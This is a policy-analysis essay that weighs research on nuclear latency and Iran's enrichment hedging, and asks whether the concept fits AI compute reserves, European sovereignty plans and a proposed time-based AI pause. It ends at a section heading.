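By 2024, Fuhrmann's catalogue of plants had grown to cover 33 countries. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk about the book, Fuhrmann (2024) described one statistical test in detail. It covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and uses their United Nations votes to measure how similar their foreign policies were. Fuhrmann used difference-in-differences, a method that here compares the change in pairs where one rival became latent with the change in other pairs over the same period. He chose or weighted the comparison pairs so that they resembled the first group beforehand.

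The rivals' policies became 8 to 12 percent more similar over at least the next six years when the newly latent state had a restrained program, but 10 to 32 percent less similar when the program was unrestrained. This supports Fuhrmann's claim that the same plants can have opposite effects. The evidence is more convincing than a comparison of latent states with other states because it follows each pair of rivals over time.

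However, votes at the United Nations are a poor measure of safety, because two rivals can vote alike more often without either becoming less willing to attack. The result also depends on sorting programs by their leaders' intentions, which researchers usually judge in hindsight. If two programs both alarmed their neighbors, the one that ended in a bomb is easier to call unrestrained.

In Fuhrmann's other tests, which address the question more directly, latent states with restrained programs had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those that were American allies eventually hosted more US troops, as Kubo might have hoped. Unrestrained programs deterred crises less reliably and carried a significant risk of preventive attack.

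Ten of the book's twenty case studies examine whether leaders believed in latent deterrence, and many leaders did. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 described latency as adding to the country's political and economic bargaining power, and Spanish officials thought it deterred countries in North Africa. This helps explain why governments hedge, but it is weak evidence that hedging works, because deterrence depends on what rivals believe.

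### Sanctions without deterrence

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely than others to be the target of a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They were more likely to start such disputes, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them. Fuhrmann and Tkach, by contrast, had found in 2015 that latent states were less likely to be targets.

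The two teams drew on much of the same information about plants but used it differently. According to *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency by Mehta and Whitlark*, Malandra's slides summarizing the article, Mehta and Whitlark counted a state as latent only if it ran a plant larger than a laboratory, and they counted only disputes in which someone died. Each of their observations was one country in one year. Fuhrmann and Tkach included laboratories and less serious disputes, and they studied pairs of countries.

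Mehta and Whitlark's stricter definitions should, if anything, have made deterrence easier to find, because Fuhrmann's theory predicts that larger plants deter more than laboratories and that latency matters most when the stakes are high. But fatal disputes and larger plants are both uncommon, so Mehta and Whitlark could easily have missed a modest effect.

Later data suggest that these definitions are not the main reason for the disagreement. Among all states from 1939 to 2004, latent states were no less likely than others to be targets, even when the analysis counted laboratories as latency and included disputes without deaths. This analysis also treats each country in each year as one observation. When researchers instead examined pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000, they did find a deterrent effect. A country was less likely to start a dispute with a latent state, even when researchers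 compared each pair only with itself at other times.

The choice between analysing countries and analysing pairs of countries therefore probably matters more than the size of the plant. Pairs suit the question better, because deterrence concerns a particular attacker and target, and researchers can control for the distance, rivalry and balance of power between them. But pairs can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a single event, such as one country opening a plant, changes that country's status in well over a hundred pairs at once.

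The studies agree more about aggression by latent states. In the data on pairs of countries, a latent state had about a 0.021 percent chance of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year, compared with 0.015 percent for other states, a 40 percent increase from a very low base. In the data on single countries, latency raised the risk of starting a dispute under both hawkish and dovish leaders. If latency makes governments bolder, they may cause some of the danger they face.

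The finding on sanctions is plausible but harder to interpret. Malandra's listed controls include alliances, rivalries, wealth and NPT membership, but not whether the state was trying to build a bomb, so the United States may have been punishing weapons programs rather than latency itself. Averaging states that sought a bomb with those that did not could also hide a deterrent effect if, as Fuhrmann argues, latency protects a state that shows restraint but endangers one that doesn't.

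### How much capacity wins concessions

A latent state may want concessions from other governments as well as protection from attack. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) studies compellence, the use of a threat to make another government do something it otherwise would not. In Volpe's cases, the threat is to move toward a bomb, and the target is usually the United States.

A country that threatens to build a bomb must convince Washington that it could do so and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. A country with little nuclear technology can't make the threat convincing, and American officials can ignore it or wait. A country very close to a bomb can make a convincing threat, but its promise to stop is hard to believe, so it may have to give up plants or accept intrusive inspections to prove that it will stop. It can lose more by doing this than it gains from the concession.

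Volpe finds that the best position is in between, at about the point where a country can produce fissile material. He tests this on three countries. South Korea sought a plutonium capability in the 1970s to stop the United States from withdrawing troops. Japan threatened to keep its civilian program free of restrictions while pressing for the return of Okinawa. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless it received help with energy.

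In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) accepts that the gamble failed for many states. Even American officials had trouble judging which states would stop short of a weapon. In 1979, some at the State Department thought Pakistan might stop if offered enough in return, but it went on to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree mainly about states beyond this middle range. Fuhrmann expects a country to deter better as it gets closer to a bomb, provided it can still reassure its rivals, but Volpe's work suggests that reassuring them also gets harder. Iran had gone well past the middle range by 2023 and had enemies who were unlikely to accept its assurances.

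### Iran's hedge

The United States helped Iran's nuclear program from the 1950s until the 1979 revolution. Iran began trying to use the program for military purposes during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. In 2002, the public learned of an enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran faced the prospect of attack from then on. That risk and international pressure led Iran to halt its covert weapons program in 2003, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*.

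Some Iranian leaders openly described the enrichment program as a source of safety. In 2005, former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbors would see that attacking it was "foolhardy". American officials had known for three years about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, under a mountain near Qom, when the United States revealed it in 2009.

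In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks latent deterrence helped make this agreement possible, presumably because Iran could give up some capacity without losing all of its protection. Mehta and Whitlark expected Iran's remaining latency to do the country more harm than good. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran moved steadily closer to a bomb.

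When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and a regional war began, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks. Brewer finds that this capability seemed to help Iran at first. Iran-backed armed groups attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States responded, and more than 170 times by February 2024. The United States also held back from censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared Iran would expand its nuclear program. But American officials were easy to deter because they wanted above all to keep the war from spreading. Israel was not as cautious toward Iran's allies.

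In April 2024, Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the general responsible for guarding its nuclear sites openly used deterrence by proliferation, warning that an Israeli attack on the sites could lead Iran to reconsider its nuclear policy. Israel struck air defenses protecting a nuclear site but not the site itself, which Iranian officials may have taken as a sign that the warning worked.

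Over the next six months, Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. On 26 October it destroyed Iran's best air defenses and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. Iranian officials made few nuclear threats that month, although the danger was greater than in April. Brewer infers that they had come to believe the threats invited attack. Israel still spared the enrichment plants, but he attributes this mainly to American pressure.

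Meanwhile, Iran was reducing the work left to build a bomb. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected computer modeling, metallurgy and explosives research that could help with a weapon. By early 2025, Iran was reportedly looking for a faster way to make a crude device. Both countries' intelligence agencies still judged that Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not approved building a bomb.

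Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, senior commanders, and scientists it accused of working on weapons. The United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and tunnels at Esfahan. The strikes set the program back considerably but did not destroy Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger campaign to bring down the Iranian government and destroy its conventional forces. Iran struck American bases and energy facilities in the Gulf and took control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Global Security Review's *The Iran War and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran announced a framework for resolving the conflict in mid-June.

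### Was Iran restrained?

Iran clearly had two of the things that Fuhrmann thinks a latent state needs. It could produce fissile material, and its stakes were as high as they could be. People disagree about whether it also met his requirement of restraint. Brewer concludes that it probably did, because its leaders had not decided to build a bomb, and that by Fuhrmann's theory it should have succeeded. He adds that Iran's program had become so advanced that the lack of a decision made little difference to its enemies.

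Two months before the June strikes, Fuhrmann wrote that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb, and that this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and encouraged calls for an attack. But he thought Iran might still deter by delayed attack or doubt if it could convince its enemies that enough of its program would survive a first strike. He suggested that this might be easier than it seemed, since Iran could move and hide centrifuges and uranium. The uranium did survive, but the prospect of its survival did not prevent the attack. Fuhrmann had also expected bombing the enrichment plants to be less attractive because they were already running, but that did not prevent the attack either.

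Israel probably had several reasons to discount the danger. Its intelligence was excellent, so it could expect to detect a rush to a bomb in time to stop it. Iran had not carried out its earlier threats, and its allies, missiles and air defenses were much weaker than before. The Trump administration was also willing to approve an attack that the Biden administration had opposed. Israel seems to have believed that attacking would make an Iranian bomb less likely, or at least no more likely, so Iran's nuclear latency could hardly deter it.

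Whether Iran counts against Fuhrmann's theory depends on what restraint means. If it means that a country's leaders have not decided to build a bomb, Iran was restrained and its latency still failed to protect it. One failure does not refute the theory, since latency is only supposed to improve a country's odds, but this was a case where it should have helped most. If restraint means that rivals believe the leaders have not decided, Iran was not restrained and its case is consistent with the theory. But a country cannot control what its rivals believe, and after any attack it would be easy to conclude that the victim must have seemed unrestrained.

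Fuhrmann classifies programs using something closer to the first meaning, though his explanation of deterrence is closer to the second. On either reading, Iran shows that a hedger can invite attack without racing for a bomb. But latency probably contributed to American caution in the first months of the war, so the case does not show that latency is useless. The 2026 campaign is weaker evidence than the 2025 strikes, because Iran no longer had a quick route to a bomb and the attackers' aims went well beyond its nuclear program.

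Commentators have drawn opposite lessons about whether Iran should have gone further. The Diplomatic Insight's *The Iran War Has Broken Nuclear Deterrence Theory* contrasts Iran with North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006 and has not suffered such an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Why There Might Be No Nuclear Plenty* (2026) argues that Iran shows how much a state can lose by pursuing nuclear weapons. North Korea is an example only of a country that got through the dangerous period before it had a bomb. If Iran had tried to finish a weapon, it might have prompted the same strikes earlier. A bomb would not have stopped every attack either, as Israel's nuclear arsenal did not prevent Iran from firing missiles at it in 2024.

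Fuhrmann kept the same three conditions in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026). He described the restraint condition as reassuring others, which Iran did not do. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan especially well placed, because they can make fissile material and few if any foreign observers think they are racing to build a bomb. All three are also American allies, so if nobody attacks them, it will be hard to tell how much of their safety comes from latency and how much from the United States.

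## What in AI development corresponds to nuclear latency?

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear weapons, but they have seldom drawn on the experience of countries that could have built those weapons and did not. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Some study the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after World War II. Others borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence, or propose international bodies and treaties modeled on the IAEA and arms control agreements. A newer group draws on the regulation of nuclear power for ways to make AI safe domestically.

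No title in Hatz's reference list mentions latency or hedging. Hickey's 2024 paper on dual-use AI probably comes closest, because it argues that inspectors will need a way to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Hatz may have missed some relevant work, because the search terms she lists include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" but not "latency" or "hedging". But she also followed up the references in the works she found, so she would probably have found a substantial literature on AI and hedging if one existed.

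Hatz argues that even comparisons that fit badly are worth making, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. This is fair as long as the comparison shows specifically how nuclear latency and AI development differ, which requires comparing them part by part.

### Matching the parts

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) compares chips to uranium. Mining and enrichment turn ore into uranium of a measurable grade. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model of greater or lesser capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, outsiders can potentially monitor them, and their products have safe and harmful uses.

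A footnote in the same work corrects the comparison, noting that chips do the processing and data is the material they process. A chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data center to an enrichment plant. By extension, a chip factory corresponds to a workshop that builds centrifuges, and the number of operations in a training run corresponds to separative work, the measure of effort in enrichment.

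| Nuclear program | AI counterpart | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Compute | Fair | Both are scarce and countable, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps changing |
| Enrichment plants | Data centers | Good | Both are large, costly and useful for civilian or dangerous purposes |
| Centrifuge workshops | Chip factories | Good | Few countries can make the equipment, and the rest depend on them |
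| Nuclear engineers | AI research staff | Good | Both have practical skill that documents do not convey, but AI staff mostly work for companies |
| Separated plutonium | Trained model weights | Poor | Anyone can copy weights, and using them does not use them up |

The separative work needed for one bomb will be the same in thirty years, but the compute needed for a given AI capability is not fixed. Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and software to bring each capability within reach of developers with less and less compute, and they warn that a legal threshold such as 10²⁶ operations can go out of date quickly. A country with a fixed stock of chips therefore drifts closer to any given capability every year without deciding anything, while falling further behind the frontier.

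Chips are harder to police than uranium in some respects. They are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them by their radiation, and inspectors cannot use the radiation measurements that many nuclear checks depend on. A highly capable model also has more uses than enriched uranium, so possessing one reveals less about its owner's purpose. But the chip supply chain is narrower. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, tries to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

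The comparison with nuclear latency fails for trained weights. People with information about bomb design have often failed to build a bomb because they still needed fissile material and practical skill. Released weights already contain the result of the expensive work. Sastry and colleagues point out that a person with moderate machine-learning skill could use them without the compute that went into training, since running a model takes much less. Japan's plutonium gives it an option that most countries lack, but downloading an open-weight model gives a country no such advantage, because everyone else can download it too.

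Research staff are a better match for nuclear engineers, and they can stay in practice more easily. Swedish physicists could not test a bomb to keep up their skills, whereas an engineer who adapts models for hospitals already does much of the work a crisis would require. But these engineers usually work for companies, which can be sold. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes Google's 2014 purchase of the British lab DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain.

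### How much compute countries have

Analysts can estimate a data center's capacity from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, and estimated each building's power supply from the cooling units on and around it. They left out one zone because it had too little cooling for AI chips. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the other buildings.

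They estimated that the site has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much.

The difference between the two countries' largest sites will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both hold, Horinger will fall from 7 percent of the largest site's capacity to about 2 percent in eighteen months.

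Horinger alone is a crude measure of China's computing capacity, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, cites a *South China Morning Post* report estimating this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is many times Horinger's capacity, but China does not control it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American labs moved in November to cut off China's access to rented and smuggled chips and to stop the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

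Levite's definition of hedging refers to a country's own technical capacity, so domestic chipmaking is the better test. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output of compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the specialized memory that AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China does have electricity in reserve, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think could help it narrow the gap. But electricity is more like uranium ore than enriched uranium, because a program needs it but it is not the main obstacle in China.

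Other countries have much less. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of global AI compute. In July 2026, the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centers. It offered up to 10 billion euros of public money and hoped investors would add at least 20 billion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend on all their capital projects in 2026.

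Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings notes that using these chips exposes the project to American jurisdiction. Sweden faced a similar problem with its Marviken reactor, because using American fuel would have meant admitting inspectors from the United States.

### A European reserve

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, apply latency to AI directly. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, but that relying entirely on American models would leave it with no fallback in a crisis. A fully European set of digital technologies might cost $300 billion and take a decade to build. They propose AI latency as a cheaper fallback, since a model Europe built in a crisis would only have to be "good enough". Japan is their clearest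 nuclear example, although it seems to have built its plants mainly for reasons other than latency.

A coalition of willing countries would carry out the plan, and each would need a national base of open-source expertise. France might use the AI company Mistral, Germany its Sovereign Tech Agency, and Britain its AI Security Institute or its Incubator for AI. The coalition would run a permanent program to adapt open-weight models and distill them (train smaller models to imitate them). Singapore's SEA-LION program already adapts American and Chinese models for its own use. The coalition would also pay for shared compute and data in its member countries, train people in every stage of model building, and have governments practice switching between suppliers.

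The remaining element is a trigger, meaning that members would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as a sudden export restriction or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of Article 5, NATO's collective defense commitment, because they fear governments would otherwise argue while services failed.

A real cutoff came a month later, in June 2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, attributes the order to domestic cybersecurity concerns and thinks officials did not seriously consider its effect on allies. European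 politicians noticed, and Fortune (2026) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

The shutdown would have met the proposed threshold, but most of the reserve could not have helped in time. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that a big data center realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. Even with the chips in place, a coalition could hardly have trained and tested a general-purpose model in two weeks. Practice in switching suppliers would have helped immediately, but it is the part of the plan least like nuclear latency because it requires no capacity to build anything.

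A year-long cutoff would be a fairer test of the rest. The trigger would still be politically awkward, since Article 5 covers armed attacks, and European governments would find it harder to agree on a joint response to an ally's domestic security policy.

### Does the reserve keep its value?

A nuclear hedger has a fixed target. The bomb that Sweden considered in 1965 would still be a devastating weapon today, and plutonium lasts for decades. By contrast, an AI model that is good enough now becomes less impressive as others improve. A data center designed to match today's largest would open 18 to 24 months later. If the largest sites keep doubling in capacity every seven months, it would then have between a sixth and an eleventh of the capacity of the largest.

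How much this matters depends on the use. A hospital can keep scheduling appointments with last year's model, but a security team is worse off if attackers have a newer one. Fortune noted that defenders were eager to get Mythos back so they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had something equally capable. An AI reserve should therefore hold its value better for ordinary public services than for defense.

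Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how a follower catches up with a leader. While the leader is ahead, the follower's capability F_B grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = R + δ × (F − F_B)

R is progress from the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute and capability grow. F is the leader's capability, and δ is the share of the gap that closes each month as the leader's knowledge spreads. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's knowledge. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are assumptions from a scenario, and the 81 percent is calculated from them, so the model only illustrates the problem.

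The example shows a weakness in the European plan. Open-weight models and distillation both let a follower learn from the leader, but the leader could restrict them in a serious dispute. If this learning stopped at the start, Gan's follower would keep only about a fifth of its speed. Leicht adds in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that even open models increasingly need a lot of compute to run. Europe would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated.

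A reserve becomes more valuable if the frontier stops moving. Suppose both countries agree to pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing. In Gan's example, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months even at the start. A pause would give AI the fixed target that nuclear hedgers have always had, so a stock of chips would work much more like a hall of centrifuges.

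A separate Chatham House (2026) paper argues that heavy spending on defense AI may give smaller and middle powers a chance to catch up to the frontier. Leicht estimates that catching up would take about $500 billion over four years, including some 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, though he admits that his chip and data-center figures could be far off. He calls anything less ambitious "sovereignty theatre", but only on the assumption that the best models give their owners a decisive advantage. If they don't, a cheaper reserve is easier to justify.

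### Deterrence or insurance

Ward-Jackson and McBride say their plan would deliver "long-term resilience and deterrence", but they do not explain how it would deter anyone. The likeliest target is an ally, the United States, as it was for Kubo in Japan. Europe's implicit threat would be to build a rival model if Washington cut it off, a mild version of what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. The threat would work only if American officials minded a European rival enough to change their plans. If Leicht is right about the June directive, they were not thinking about Europe at all, and the threat cannot influence them unless they consider it.

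A strong reserve could also provoke the United States. Leicht gave 80,000 Hours the example of a follower that stays four months behind and releases its models openly. Americans would have only four months to prepare defenses before any dangerous capability they had developed became available to everyone, and their companies would have the same four months to sell exclusive models before a free one undercut them. Washington could respond without a military strike. Brookings suggests that it could attach conditions to chip licenses or use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part.

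Ward-Jackson has since put bargaining first. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, he proposes that middle powers pool the parts of the AI supply chain they control and trade them for access to frontier models. He concedes that the best of these assets, the Dutch company ASML, has given Europe almost no leverage and has attracted American pressure, even though it is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. A coalition might do better, as he hopes, but nobody has seriously tried one.

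The reserve's value as insurance does not depend on what the US government thinks. A European hospital could switch to a substitute model even if no American official knew the substitute existed. This is a good argument for AI latency, but it is the same reason hospitals keep backup generators and has little to do with nuclear strategy.

### Spreading the risk across suppliers

Chatham House's paper on middle powers uses "hedging" for a different policy. It describes four approaches: specializing in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, sharing capacity with other countries, and hedging. A hedging country buys from several foreign suppliers and builds its own systems only where independence is essential. Japan, the main example, uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and invests in Japanese-language models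 for government services.

*Brokerage in the Black Box*, a 2026 paper, also uses "hedging" to mean a diplomatic strategy, listing "delay and hedging" among the ways that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence between rival powers. Chatham House's hedger keeps the option of buying what it does not have from someone else, whereas a nuclear hedger keeps the option of making it.

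The two policies overlap in how they prepare for an emergency. Chatham House advises hedging countries to set aside money and negotiate alternative partnerships in advance, which is close to what Ward-Jackson and McBride want from government buyers. It also warns that buying from American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious, especially in defense. Nuclear hedgers also have trouble reassuring others, but in their case the fear is that they will build a bomb.

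Buying from several suppliers protects a country only if one can fail without the others failing too. In June 2026, a European company could have moved its work from Fable to another developer's model. But if Washington restricted Nvidia's chips, many suppliers that seem independent would run short of chips at the same time.

### Who would be hedging?

Governments behind the frontier have good reason to want the option of building advanced AI, but most of them are not deliberately holding back. Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend latency because Europe cannot afford the frontier, whereas Japan could afford a bomb but has political reasons not to build one. A country that stops because it lacks money or chips is less capable, not latent, and building a reserve would be its first step toward latency. South Korea may be further along than most. Brookings reports that the country's science ministry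 counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones.

The United States and China are using their capacity, so they would look much more like nuclear hedgers if they agreed to stop. Gan examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the two countries would pause in 2035, when models reach the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Each country would keep its data centers and researchers during the pause, so it could still resume early.

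Companies already hold back some of what they have built. *Fable in Shackles* describes trusted-access programs, which let only approved customers use the strongest models and so turn developers, and sometimes the US government, into "kingmakers". But a company that has trained a model and not released it is already past latency, like a state with an undeclared bomb.

The Colossus 1 data center may be a better example of corporate latency. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user. A developer that rents out its chips could take them back when the contract allows and use them to train its own frontier model.

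Governments can also override a company's choices. The June directive interrupted a release that Anthropic had already made, and Fortune described American policy in July as essentially a licensing regime for frontier models. A government that can stop a release has some claim to the company's capacity. Britain has a much weaker claim to DeepMind's, because the researchers in London work for an American owner.

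## How close is close, and can the distance be measured for AI?

A reserve of chips and trained staff helps in an emergency only if it can produce a working model before the emergency ends. A rival worried about the reserve also wants to know how long that would take, because it limits the rival's time to react. For nuclear programs, governments usually estimate breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb after deciding to do so. The AI equivalent would be the time needed to get from a permitted capability to a dangerous one, which is much harder to estimate.

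### One year for Iran

Analysts estimate a country's breakout time from how much enriched uranium it holds, how far that uranium is enriched, and how fast its centrifuges work. Iran's breakout time was about two to three months before an interim deal in 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The 2015 agreement lengthened it to about a year. Iran accepted limits of 3.67 percent on enrichment and 300 kilograms on its stock of uranium gas, both for 15 years. For 10 years it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type.

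The one-year target was set for diplomatic rather than technical reasons. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that a year would give other countries time to respond if Iran moved to build weapons. A single figure also made it easier to judge a package of technical limits. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure was helpful in "explaining the deal and selling it politically". Critics cited the same figure in objecting that the agreement allowed only 12 months to respond, and only for a decade.

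Breakout time leaves out weaponization, the rest of the work on a bomb. In 2015, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need about a year for this work and could do it while enriching uranium. Enrichment was also expected to take about a year, so breakout time happened to be a fair guide to how soon Iran could have a weapon. By March 2022, Iran needed as little as one week to produce the material, but the estimate for weaponization was still about a year. Anyone who heard only the shorter figure could easily have concluded that a bomb was days away.

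Making a warhead small enough for a missile would take longer still. A single untested device would have little military value, so a government would probably want several. The Arms Control Association points out that building several would require more material and time, and would increase the risk of detection.

The one-year estimate also assumed that Iran would use the plants inspectors were already watching. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government had long thought Iran more likely to use secret plants, though neither the government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that any exist. The limits were still useful, because the only quick route they left Iran was to build and run a plant unnoticed.

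A short breakout time does not show that a state has decided to build a bomb either. After the United States left the agreement, Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and by June 2020 its estimated breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance and offered to reverse the steps in return for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran had moved closer to deciding to build a bomb.

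Finally, the figure is only as reliable as the inspections behind it. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran during the June 2025 strikes and has not been able to examine the damaged plants. In May 2026, the physicist John Holdren wrote in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that it was impossible to say how long Iran would now need, partly because there is no public information on how much of its uranium is easily accessible or how many centrifuges survived.

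### Most of the work comes early

Iran's breakout time could fall from a year to a week because most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the low levels. The table shows how much of the work needed to reach 90 percent is done by each level. The figures come from the standard formula for separative work, assuming the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| Enrichment level | Typical use | Share of the work already done |
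|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Power reactors | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | Research reactors | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | Few civilian uses; Iran's highest level | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | Weapons | 100 percent |

Published figures agree closely. Holdren, using a slightly higher final target of 93 percent, calculates that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the total effort and enriching it to 60 percent takes 97 percent. The Arms Control Association estimates that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort.

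The pattern arises because most of the uranium-238 is already gone by 5 percent enrichment. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's infographic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a plant removes 860 of every 1,000 uranium atoms to reach that level, another 105 to reach 20 percent, and only 27 more to reach about 90 percent. Each of the later atoms takes more effort to remove, but there are far fewer of them.

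This is why the 2015 agreement limited the enrichment level and the size of the uranium stockpile as well as the number of centrifuges. Holdren estimated that all of Iran's centrifuges together, before the strikes, could not have fueled its one large power reactor. Yet in May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could probably make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than a week, because it would have started with uranium already enriched to nearly that level.

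### A pause defined by time

In September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, a proposal for an AI pause modeled on the Iran agreement appeared. Most plans for a pause would freeze models at their current level, ban some dangerous capability, or cap the compute that a developer may own or use in one training run. The proposal's author thinks these limits miss the main danger, which is that a permitted model may be harmless itself but leave a rogue developer so close to building a harmful one that nobody could intervene in time.

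The author would set the limit so that a skilled, well-resourced team would need at least two to three years to get from what the pause allows to AI that can improve itself without human help, or that can help people carry out biological attacks. Regulators could meet this target by limiting models, chips or both. A stricter limit on chips would let them permit a stronger model, much as Iran's negotiators could have traded centrifuges against uranium.

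The target is longer than Iran's because the author expects the estimate to be wrong. Institutions need about a year to react, and AI progress is hard to predict. If a planned three years turned out to be one, institutions would still have enough time, but a planned year might turn out to be four months. The authority running the pause could also adjust the limit. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could order developers to destroy their strongest models and return to weaker ones.

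A wide margin is sensible, but part of the argument for it is mistaken. The author contrasts AI, where each advance makes the next one faster, with uranium, where every pound takes the same work however much a country already has. This is true of a country that makes one batch after another from natural uranium, but it misjudges how close a country is once it has enriched material. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes about a fortieth of the total work, although it looks like a third of the distance. In both fields the last stretch can be much shorter than it looks, and the Iran agreement's limits took account of this.

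The important difference from uranium is that AI helps build its successor. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is a better starting material for further enrichment, but it doesn't make centrifuges work faster or help engineers design new ones. An AI model can write training code and test ideas for the people developing the next model, even if they train that model from scratch. An analyst can calculate how long a country needs to finish enriching its uranium by dividing the remaining work by the capacity of its plants. For AI, the pace of development changes as the work advances, and nobody has a reliable formula for how much.

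Iran's engineers also got faster by learning from their work with advanced centrifuges and enrichment to 60 percent. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that this knowledge could permanently keep Iran's breakout time below one year. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials similarly judged that breakout would take less than a year even if Iran returned to all the 2015 limits.

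The same problem would weaken the most drastic part of the September proposal, its author's instinct that a pause should begin by destroying at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The people who trained those models would remember how they did it and would probably need less time to do it again.

### How a follower catches up

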